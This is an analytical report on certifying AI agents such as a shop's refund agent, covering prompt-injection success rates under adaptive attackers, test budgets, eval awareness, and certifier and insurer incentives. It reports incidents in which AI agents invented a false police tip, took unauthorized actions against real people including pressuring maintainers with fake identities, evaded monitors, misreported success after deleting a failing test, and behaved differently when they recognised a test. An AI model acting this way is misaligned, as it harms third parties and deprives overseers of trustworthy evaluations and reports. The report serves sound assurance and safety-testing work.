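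An attack's chance of success also depends on the environment the agent works in. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 tries. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on one try and 78.6% within 200. Added safeguards lowered the 200-try figure to 57.1%.

| Model | Test | Less effort | More effort |
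|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no added safeguards | 17.8% in 1 try | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks | 0.5% in 1 try | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks | 0.2% in 1 try | 2.0% in 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive attackers, outer filters off | 13% in 150 tries | 34% in 320 |

Only the two rows on Gray Swan's attacks can be compared with each other. They suggest that Anthropic cut the attacks' success rate by more than half in one model generation. Nothing in the table supports a claim that the problem is solved when attackers have plenty of time.

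*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with a challenge called IPI Black. It offered $300,000 in prizes, and its sponsors included Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another sponsor, Reflection AI, participants attack "production agent harnesses", the software that companies actually put around their models. The contest is therefore closer to what a certificate covers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that skilled participants in the 2024 contest could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and that the models have become substantially more robust since.

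### If most attackers reuse known methods

A defender of fixed test sets can reply that few real attackers behave like a large group of Gemini models. Most copy attacks that worked elsewhere, so an agent that resists the known attacks will resist most of the attacks it faces.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections from web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. They built a benchmark mostly from these and replayed the original wording against seven models on 1,024 tasks. Only 0.49% to 4.00% of the attacks succeeded. An agent that can't handle these attacks should not be reading the open web, and testing with a fixed set is an easy way to identify such an agent. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, even though their own attacks got past every filter they tried.

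But Chen and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise each injection up to 64 times, using feedback from the failed tries:

| Model | Original wording | After up to 64 tries | After up to 64 tries, where the goal was to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The last column is the most relevant to a refund agent because a refund changes the shop's records, whereas many of the other goals were only to alter the agent's answer.

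The models' ranking also changes when the attacker adapts. A tester who allowed at most 1% of the original attacks to succeed would pass Kimi K2 and fail Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 held up far better against adapted attacks. So this fixed set doesn't reliably screen out weak agents, because most of its attacks are too weak to reveal differences between the models.

A better fixed set would use attacks that have beaten strong models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their contest on every model. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while no attack that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An agent that fails against attacks that have beaten strong models is probably weak in general, but one that passes may be resistant only to older attacks.

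The sample in *BrowseSafe++* also can't show that inventive attacks are rare. Chen and colleagues started with pages flagged by a detection model or a list of suspicious phrases, then kept those that other models also classified as attacks. The sample therefore excludes any injection subtle enough to escape detection. Someone who plants text on a web page also usually gets no reply, whereas a customer of the refund agent learns within seconds whether a message worked.

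### If the tester adds new attacks every quarter

AIUC revises its standard and repeats its tests quarterly, which answers the complaint that a fixed set of tests becomes outdated. Similarly, Gray Swan held its prompt injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and Google says it is continually searching for and cataloguing new attacks on its office software.

Updating the tests makes a later pass worth more than an earlier one. If a new attack method becomes public in March and the April tests include it, a buyer learns how the agent handles that method, which last year's audit couldn't have shown. Updates also make it harder for a company to train its agent on the tests.

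Updates can't include an attack that someone will develop next week for this particular agent, and developing one may not take long. *AutoPI* (2026), which compares automated attackers, reports that one method made about 100 attempts per minute on two graphics processors. At that speed, the 320 tries that Gemini 4 Argon used on each scenario would take just over three minutes, while AIUC's tests are three months apart. A real service would probably slow the attacker down by limiting requests, but the limits would have to be very severe to make 320 tries take three months.

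A quarterly test can cover attackers who adapt if the tester runs an adaptive search for attacks each time, instead of only adding recently discovered attacks to the test list.

### If permissions limit the damage

The strongest reply is to assume that an attacker will eventually succeed and to design the system so that success gains them little. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that no model is completely immune and says it aims to make attacks harder and costlier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that companies need limits in the design of the system as well as better-trained models. A NIST request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions "least privilege", the old security principle of giving each component only the access its job requires.

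A limit of this kind avoids the problem with averages and maximums. If the refund tool's code rejects anything above $100, it does so whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to do, because the check doesn't depend on the attacker's text. Ordinary tests are good evidence here. A tester can try $100, $101, a negative amount and a different currency, and can also read the code.

But the limit still allows repeated refunds below it, such as $90 each. An attacker with 50 orders under various names and a delivery note that reliably triggers a refund would get $4,500. A daily cap has to be low enough to limit such losses but still allow for the legitimate refunds requested in the week after Christmas. Privacy breaches are harder to limit with a cap, because an agent that handles deliveries has to see addresses, and disclosing even one to a customer's violent former partner could be very serious.

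A certificate can therefore base a claim about the largest possible loss on the agent's permissions, provided the auditor has checked them. The auditor still needs attack tests to support a claim about how often attacks succeed within those permissions.

### What would make a test more informative

The most useful addition would be a stated attacker budget, meaning how much effort the tester put into breaking each scenario before recording a pass. One try per scenario shows almost nothing about whether the agent can withstand a persistent attacker. But at 320 tries per scenario, 3,000 tests would cover only nine scenarios, and passing all nine would still be compatible with the attacker breaking 28% of all such scenarios.

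A tester who runs more tests can cover many scenarios and also try each one many times. Trying each of 150 scenarios 320 times takes 48,000 runs, or about eight hours at 100 runs per minute. The agent's computing would add to the cost, but this doesn't seem excessive for a product that handles other people's money.

The number of tries doesn't fully describe the budget, though. On the same two processors, a rival method made about two attempts per minute, compared with 100 for *AutoPI*'s. *Divide and Inject* (2026) warns that equal numbers of tries don't mean equal time, computing or money. Google DeepMind's results show that the choice of attacking model can matter even more. A report should therefore give the number of tries, the resources used, the attacking model, and what the attacker knew about the defences and saw after each failure.

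One way to set the test budget is to tie it to what an attacker stands to gain. *AutoPI*'s main method used 51 processor-hours to attack all of AgentDojo. At an assumed $3 per hour, that is about $150, less than two capped refunds. The delivery note that works on 50 orders is worth $4,500 to an attacker, so the shop would learn very little from a test that stops after $20 of effort about attackers who weigh their spending against that gain.

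Human testers are still worth adding. In a subset of the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, automated search broke 69% of the scenarios and people broke all of them, although the comparison set one program against the combined efforts of more than 500 contest participants. By late 2026, Kurakin and colleagues thought that human contests might be nearing saturation on Gemini models, while their swarm's attacks were still succeeding. People are probably most valuable where automated attackers have had less practice. *GPT-Red* reports that its attacker has had less training in long conversations and in attacks through images or other media, and long conversations are common for a refund agent.

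Good human testers may also be hard to hire. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to do this work as the attacks have become more technical. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends public contests to see what dedicated attackers can find, and a certifier could do something similar by offering a bounty for successful attacks on a copy of the agent.

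The test, like a retest after a repair, should use attacks the developer hasn't seen. CAISI's practice of scoring new attacks on held-back tasks is also worth copying, because it distinguishes a general weakness from an attack that happens to work on one scenario. For example, a certifier could develop attacks on delivery notes for kettles and score them on orders for shoes.

Finally, the report should show how success changes with effort instead of giving a single rate. For Gemini 4 Argon, the attackers broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 tries and another 21 in the next 170, so a tester who stopped at 150 would have missed more than half of the scenarios that broke. If the chance of success per try had stayed the same as in the first 150, the total after 320 would have been about 26, not 34. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could partly be luck, but it is what one would expect from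 attackers who learn from their failures. The k-tries formula, which overestimated the risk from repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, would have underestimated it here.

A curve also lets buyers find the part that applies to them. If the shop locks an account after ten suspicious requests, the success rate within ten tries is a reasonable starting point. The actual rate could be higher, because the attacker can open more accounts, or practise on another company's agent built on the same model and arrive with an attack that already works.

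## From the agent that was tested to the agent in use

Suppose a tester searches hard for attacks, publishes the whole curve, and the refund agent still passes. The shop's owner can apply that result to next month's customers only if four other conditions hold. The agent customers use has to be the one the tester attacked, and it has to behave in the shop as it did in the test. The failures that matter have to be the ones attacks cause. Finally, the remaining failure rate has to be tolerable at the number of conversations the shop handles.

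### Whether it is still the same agent

The shop can rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon. It can also connect a third tool, raise the refund cap or switch to a cheaper language model. Even if the shop changes nothing, the model's developer may replace the model. After any of these changes, customers are talking to a system that no tester has attacked.

Some changes make the agent safer, as the drop in successful attacks from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 suggests. But the setting can matter more than the model, as the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's coding and screen-control results showed. A new data source can also give attackers a route that the test couldn't have covered. If the shop gives the agent access to product reviews in June, April's tests don't show how it handles an instruction hidden in a review.

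Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor has similar discretion over tools, data flows and deployment context. It could get its agent certified with only the look-up tool connected, then sell it with the refund tool as well. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope is just "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

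AIUC's July 2026 proposal to the Financial Stability Board defines the agentic system more specifically. A certificate that listed the version or setting of each part, from the prompts to the points of human approval, would let a buyer check whether the agent in use differs from the one tested. However, the proposal was a response to a consultation and doesn't oblige vendors to list anything.

Quarterly retests catch some changes. A July retest could include attacks through product reviews if the tester knows that the agent now reads them. But if the shop changes something every two weeks, the version the tester attacked is out of date for about 11 of the 13 weeks in a quarter. The retests also repeat only the technical tests. Limebear says the technical and legal controls are re-audited annually, so if someone removes the daily refund cap in February, a month after the audit, the auditor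 may not look at that setting again until the following January.

Between retests, AIUC-1 relies mostly on the company, which should test changes before deploying them and formally approve the larger ones. These rules are sensible, but the evidence then comes from the people who want to ship the change. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Safe, as They See It* that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. On that view, giving an agent access to a production database means checking the evidence again, even if the model is the same. The shop would need new outside tests after adding a tool or raising the refund cap, but not after making the greeting friendlier.

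This problem is larger for platforms, because each customer writes its own instructions and connects its own tools. ElevenLabs holds a certificate for its voice platform, yet Immobiliare.it still got one for its own agent, which answers property enquiries around the clock. Limebear claims that the platform covers up to 75% of the 51 requirements. Even at 75%, about 13 would remain.

It makes sense to inherit some evidence from the platform, such as how it stores its logs, but much less sense to inherit a test of what the agent tells a caller about a particular flat. Limebear doesn't list which requirements carry over, but it mentions that Immobiliare.it spent engineering time configuring tests, so AIUC presumably tested that agent separately. A company that builds on ElevenLabs without having its own agent tested has evidence about the platform but very little about that agent.

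### Whether the agent behaves the same way in a test

A model that can recognise a test might behave differently during it. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025, which *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. Needham's team asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best overall score was 0.83, and the best score on agents' transcripts was 0.95.

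Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. These scores aren't directly comparable with Needham's because the transcripts were different. But within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. The models were answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked.

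The models also mistook real work for tests. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models read transcripts of real coding sessions and answered two questions about each, and about half of the answers were "test". If agents make the same mistake when nobody asks, an agent that behaves better whenever it suspects a test will also behave better in much of its real work.

It is harder to measure whether recognizing a test changes what an agent does. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen tried to do so in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (November 2026). They compared agents' decisions in tests with similar decisions in production, in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, so in this case the tests made the models look less safe than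 they were.

The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was a test made no significant difference, but giving them the right or the wrong objective moved the scores far in opposite directions. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection.

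A plausible explanation for the 18% is that a model guarding against prompt injection mistakes a real warning for text planted by an attacker and ignores it. For the refund agent, the warning could be a note from the shop's fraud team that an order is under investigation.

That experiment should worry a certifier even though the tests erred on the cautious side. A certifier's delivery notes really are prompt injection tests, and if they look like tests, the agent will correctly guess their purpose and score better than it would in the shop. Mixing in genuine notes that the agent ought to follow would make that guess less useful.

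There is also some early evidence that some models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the author added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment. Hsu and Arnesen found that merely mentioning a test did very little, so the effect probably depends on both the model and the task.

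In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal states connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the choices changed or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a buyer can't correct a test score without knowing whether it is too high or too low.

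A model's written remarks about being tested are a weaker guide. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a possible alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to SEIKOURI, however, OpenAI said in December 2026 that each new generation of its models shows more awareness of tests. Both can be true, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

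One remedy is to build tests from real use, as the OpenAI paper cited earlier, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, does. Its method takes production conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening unchanged, and has the new model continue from there. A certifier could plant a malicious delivery note in a replayed conversation from the shop, and the test would look much more natural than a scenario written from scratch.

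The certifier could also use the ordinary requests in the test set to check whether the agent behaves differently in testing and in use. If the agent transfers 3% of real customers to a human employee but 15% of simulated ones, its behavior differs, and its test results on attacks may be misleading too. A few hundred ordinary test conversations would be enough to detect a difference of that size.

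### Failures without an attacker

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide, although nobody had tried to make it misbehave. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of the pages had a tip form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four categories of unintended action, one of which is submitting sensitive forms when Claude should not have. It describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

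Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that these instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, but the page contained no description. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

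The refund agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose the shop's instructions cover refunds and customer data in detail but don't mention the courier's claims form. An agent trying to settle a complaint about a broken kettle might fill in that form and invent the details the customer didn't provide. A set of 3,000 jailbreaks and prompt injections could easily miss this failure, because it can happen without an attack, when an honest customer has an ordinary problem.

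The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious case during its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, during a routine evaluation of hacking ability. Agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. In the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, AISI counted 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) adds that all 19 occurred in 10 of the attempts.

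Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts nine of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 in this group. In one, according to Brinsa, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainers to accept it. The maintainers refused after an outside developer warned them.

The rate of nine in 43, or 21%, isn't a forecast for a customer-service agent, because AISI had switched off some safeguards, deliberately allowed internet access, and given the agents the task of breaking into a simulated network. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In both incidents, an agent was pursuing a task that someone had legitimately given it, under incomplete rules.

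Replays of the British incident also show how hard it is to tell whether newer models behave better or are just better at recognising tests. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's newer models started the same attack in 0% to 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested explains the drop. AISI is less sure, because newer Anthropic models mention being evaluated far more often in AISI's tests.

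An agent that is careful only when it thinks the consequences are real can also do harm by mistaking a real system for a simulation. When Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had broken into real systems, it first thought the models had believed the targets were part of a simulation. According to Brinsa, the company later decided that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, since the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real.

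Figures from real use are scarcer. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding agent sessions for the research group Transluce. About 2% of them, or roughly 170, contained a severe case of evading a monitor, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete. The refund agent would misrepresent success in a similar way if it told a customer that the money was on its way after the payment system had rejected the request.

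AIUC-1 covers part of this by requiring outside tests for hallucinations and wrong tool calls, both of which can happen without an attacker. A tester can go further by including tasks that can't be done within the rules, or rules with a gap in them, and seeing what the agent does. Observed failures are a good source of such cases. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model because of incidents, built new tests from them, and found that improving on those tests made the model's behaviour safer in production. OpenAI also recommends tests about as long as the real tasks; shorter tests miss failures that begin late in a conversation.

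### One million conversations a month

Take a large retailer whose agent has one million conversations a month, 0.1% of them hostile. That makes 1,000 attacks. If the agent passed 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.1%, so the retailer should expect at most

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1

successful attack a month. An average of one doesn't mean one every month. At that average, a month has a 37% chance of no successes and an 8% chance of three or more.

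The three numbers multiply, so an error in any of them matters equally:

| Conversations a month | Hostile share | Success rate per attack | Expected successes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 million | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 10,200 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2 |

The fourth row shows what the retailer could face if the 3,000 tests were 150 scenarios, each in 20 closely related wordings. The last row shows the small shop, which has a much higher share of hostile conversations than the retailer but far fewer expected successful attacks.

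A certifier can estimate only the success rate. The retailer knows how many messages it receives, but the share that are hostile is mostly a guess, because a well-made attack looks like an ordinary complaint. That share also depends on whether attacks succeed. Once an attacker finds a message that always works, others will copy it, and if 100 of the month's 1,000 attacks use it, the retailer has 100 successes instead of one.

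A retailer that can accept only one successful attack a year needs an attack success rate below one in 12,000. Showing this takes about 36,000 tests with no successful attacks, or six hours of testing at the 100 runs per minute that one automated attacker reached. A company with a million customers a month could easily run that many.

If the agent makes a serious mistake in 0.01% of the other 999,000 conversations, which involve no attacker, the retailer has about 100 ordinary failures a month, compared with one from attacks. To bring ordinary failures down to one a month, the agent would have to fail less than about once in a million of these conversations, and supporting that claim would take three million tests without a failure. A certificate based on simulated attacks could therefore be accurate about attacks and still leave out nearly all of the harm, unless a successful attack does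 far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

The retailer gets a million ordinary conversations every month without paying testers. It can check the payment system for refunds that break the rules across all of them, and people can read a sample to find failures that the payment system doesn't record. Logs are much less useful for attacks, which are rare and easy to miss, so it makes sense to spend most of the testing budget on simulated attacks.

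### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from a test set in which nothing went wrong. If the tester runs each attack once, the model will probably pass both on a wording that would work once in 500 runs and on one that would never work. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that one output from the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries rises.

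Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches, roughly the worst that a user would meet in n queries. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that

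−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fit. Every tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, which is less than 1.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 wordings of the delivery-note attack. One in 100 works with a probability of at least one in 10,000, and one in 1,000 works with a probability of at least one in 500. The values of −ln Q are 9.21 and 6.21, so the factor is about 0.67. (Two points are enough to illustrate the method, although a real forecast would use ten.)

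| Number of wordings | −ln Q | Success rate of the worst wording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.21 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.19 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.83 | 5.9% |

Running each of the 1,000 wordings once would almost certainly have produced no refunds. Yet the worst of 100,000 wordings is forecast to work about one time in 17, which is often enough for an attacker who can send it repeatedly to get a refund.

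Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. Underestimates are the worse error for safety, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since the true value for a forecast of 1.5% could be 15%.

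A second kind of forecast is closer to the retailer's problem. If users send n queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even when every p is small. Jones and colleagues forecast it for up to 500,000 queries, and their method again did better than the simpler one.

A certifier would need many test runs to measure the probabilities. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the chance of a specific answer directly from the model's own probabilities for each word. That calculation isn't possible for a refund that depends on several messages and two tools, so the tester has to run each attack repeatedly. Measuring a chance of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of runs of a single wording. In a smaller experiment with repeated runs, the researchers generated at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries,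 or at least a million in total.

The forecasts also assume that users will send the same mix of queries as the tester, only more of them, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues say this and suggest building the test set from past usage. For the retailer, such a test set would predict ordinary mistakes better than attacks, because next month's honest customers will probably resemble last month's.

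### What engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers who worked on flight-control software had faced the same difficulty in a more extreme form. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not nearly enough, and they concluded that nobody could establish such rates by testing.

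Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what someone should believe after a long run without failures. If that person starts with no idea of the failure rate and has seen t clean trials, the chance that the next s trials will also be clean is about

t / (t + s)

After any clean run, the chance of another equally long one is about 50%. For the retailer, 3,000 clean tests give a 50% chance that the agent will withstand the next 3,000 attacks, or three months' worth, and a 20% chance that it will withstand a year's worth. A buyer who already has good reasons to trust the agent can be more optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence counts, such as how the developers built the software, but doubted that it could ever close the gap between what tests could show and the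 extremely low failure rates aviation needed.

Most AI agents don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The retailer's 36,000 tests are affordable, and a tester can run them overnight. But the 1993 arguments apply fully when one failure would be disastrous, as with the shop's customer database, where the owner's limit would have required 720,000 independent clean tests. Agents also change more often than most flight software. Evidence about an old version applies to the new one only to the extent that the two are similar, so a vendor that replaces its model every few months may never collect enough clean tests on any one version.

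Butler and Finelli also examined the usual way around the problem, combining several safeguards. If 1% of attacks succeed against the model and a filter misses 1%, the two together let through only 0.01%, provided they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could demonstrate independence at the rates they needed. It is clearly doubtful for the refund agent, because the filter is often another language model and the same wording may get past both. In that case the combined rate could be close to 1%. A cap in the refund tool's code doesn't have that weakness.

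## Who runs the test, who pays and who relies on the result

All the failure rates above assume that the tester tries equally hard to break every agent. Testers have a lot of discretion over which attacks to try, when to stop searching and whether a leaked address counts as critical. A tester who gains from a pass can decide each of these in whatever way makes a pass more likely, without falsifying anything.

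Suppose half the agents that apply for a certificate are good enough and half aren't. One tester has nothing to gain from the verdict. Another loses a customer with every failure and tends to give agents the benefit of the doubt. With invented pass rates, the two testers' verdicts are worth different amounts:

| Tester | Good agents that pass | Bad agents that pass | Chance that a passing agent is good | Chance that a failing agent is bad |
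|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to gain | 95% | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Gains from a pass | 99% | 40% | 71% | 98% |

A pass from the second tester is worth much less than one from the first, although a failure is slightly more convincing. The difference is smaller when the tester has little discretion. For example, the refund tool either rejects a $101 refund or pays it, whoever makes the request.

### One company in several roles

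Korman objects to AIUC combining roles that range from writing the standard to selling the insurance. Zeltser cites this objection in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and calls the chain of incentives the most consequential question about the scheme's structure.

Zeltser also points out that the vendor chooses its own auditor and that audit firms compete for repeat business. Promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, and the same competition could affect how closely an AIUC-1 auditor reads the evidence. AIUC accredits AIUC-1's auditors itself, whereas an outside body accredits the firms that certify companies to ISO 42001.

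AIUC also helps companies prepare. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host invests in AIUC, that the smallest customer had two or three employees when they started working together. AIUC had to help it put in the required security measures and fix the problems the tests found. This help probably makes the agent more secure, but a tester who recommended a filter has a reason to believe that it works.

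According to Zeltser, the closest precedent is the credit rating business before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings. The developer of an agent likewise pays AIUC a yearly fee. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, agreed on the podcast that prices broadly run from five to six figures.

A bond issuer that disliked its rating could go to another agency, but only AIUC can issue an AIUC-1 certificate. A vendor that fails must repair its agent or leave the scheme, which should make it easier for AIUC to refuse a pass. That advantage may not last, because Mindgard expects competing standards for agents, most likely from NIST.

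Payment also affects how much testing gets done. Kvist said that when AIUC stops testing is a judgement call that depends on how much assurance the market wants and will pay for. A longer search for attacks costs the developer more, while much of the benefit goes to the developer's customers. Large buyers can push for more testing. According to KPMG, an accounting firm with a certificate of its own, the consortium behind AIUC-1 includes more than 250 security leaders from large companies, many of which buy agents.

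### How much AIUC loses when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the rating agency Moody's stood to lose only trust when its ratings proved wrong, while losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. He prefers to compare AIUC to Underwriters Laboratories, the safety-testing organisation that insurers funded around 1900, when electrical faults were burning down houses.

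Dattani said AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers without holding the risk itself. The insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so it would earn much less or nothing after large losses. Kvist added that insurers would then stop working with AIUC, which would put it out of business.

Mindgard describes a similar arrangement. AIUC receives a commission on the premiums it writes and possibly a further commission that depends on how the policies perform. A licensed insurer issues the policies, with Beazley named as one partner. So AIUC can lose income when a certified agent fails, but the insurer pays the claims.

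The strength of that incentive depends on the size of each payment. Suppose a weak refund agent would bring AIUC a $50,000 certification fee and a $40,000 insurance premium. AIUC keeps 15% of the premium, or $6,000, and also gets 20% of the insurer's profit on all its policies. The agent will cause an expected $150,000 a year in claims. Ignoring other costs, the results of certifying and insuring it are:

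| | AIUC | Insurer, before AIUC's profit share |
|---|---|---|
| Certification fee | +$50,000 | 0 |
| Premium | +$6,000 | +$34,000 |
| Expected claims | 0 | −$150,000 |
| AIUC's smaller profit share | −$23,200 | 0 |
| Total | +$32,800 | −$116,000 |

Under these invented terms, certifying a bad agent costs the insurer $116,000 but still earns AIUC money. AIUC would lose money only if expected claims exceeded $314,000 a year. If the vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC keeps the whole fee and no claim can reduce its commission.

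A share of profit also gives little protection against a disaster. If the insurer normally makes $1 million a year on these policies, AIUC's share is $200,000. A single $10 million claim would cost AIUC only that $200,000, unless the contract carries losses forward.

The threat of losing its insurers is a stronger incentive, because AIUC can't sell policies without them, but it works slowly. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects the data needed to price the risk (TBPN Digest, *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*, 2026). Investors evidently accept that, since the company has raised $40 million (Neely, *AIUC $40m*, 2026).

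AIUC's reply is therefore partly right. It has a financial stake that the rating agencies lacked, but a much smaller one than an insurer's. Underwriters Laboratories is also an imperfect comparison, because the insurers that paid fire claims funded the laboratory. AIUC-1 would be closer to that model if the insurers commissioned the attack tests and could reject AIUC's verdict.

### What the insurance covers

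ElevenLabs announced on 11 February 2026 that it was the first company to go live with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers its voice agents. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the company said the test results enabled "leading insurers" to offer the policy.

The insurance covers data leakage, unauthorised advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest. Each company names the three to five risks that worry it most and buys cover for those. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have quite different policies.

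Some certificate holders may have no insurance, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a certificate comes with cover. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, writes that customers who use a certified agent are covered through Lloyd's, the London insurance market. But Mindgard describes insurance as a separate product that companies may buy after certification. The founders' account supports Mindgard's, since Dattani said some low-risk products need outside testing but no insurance.

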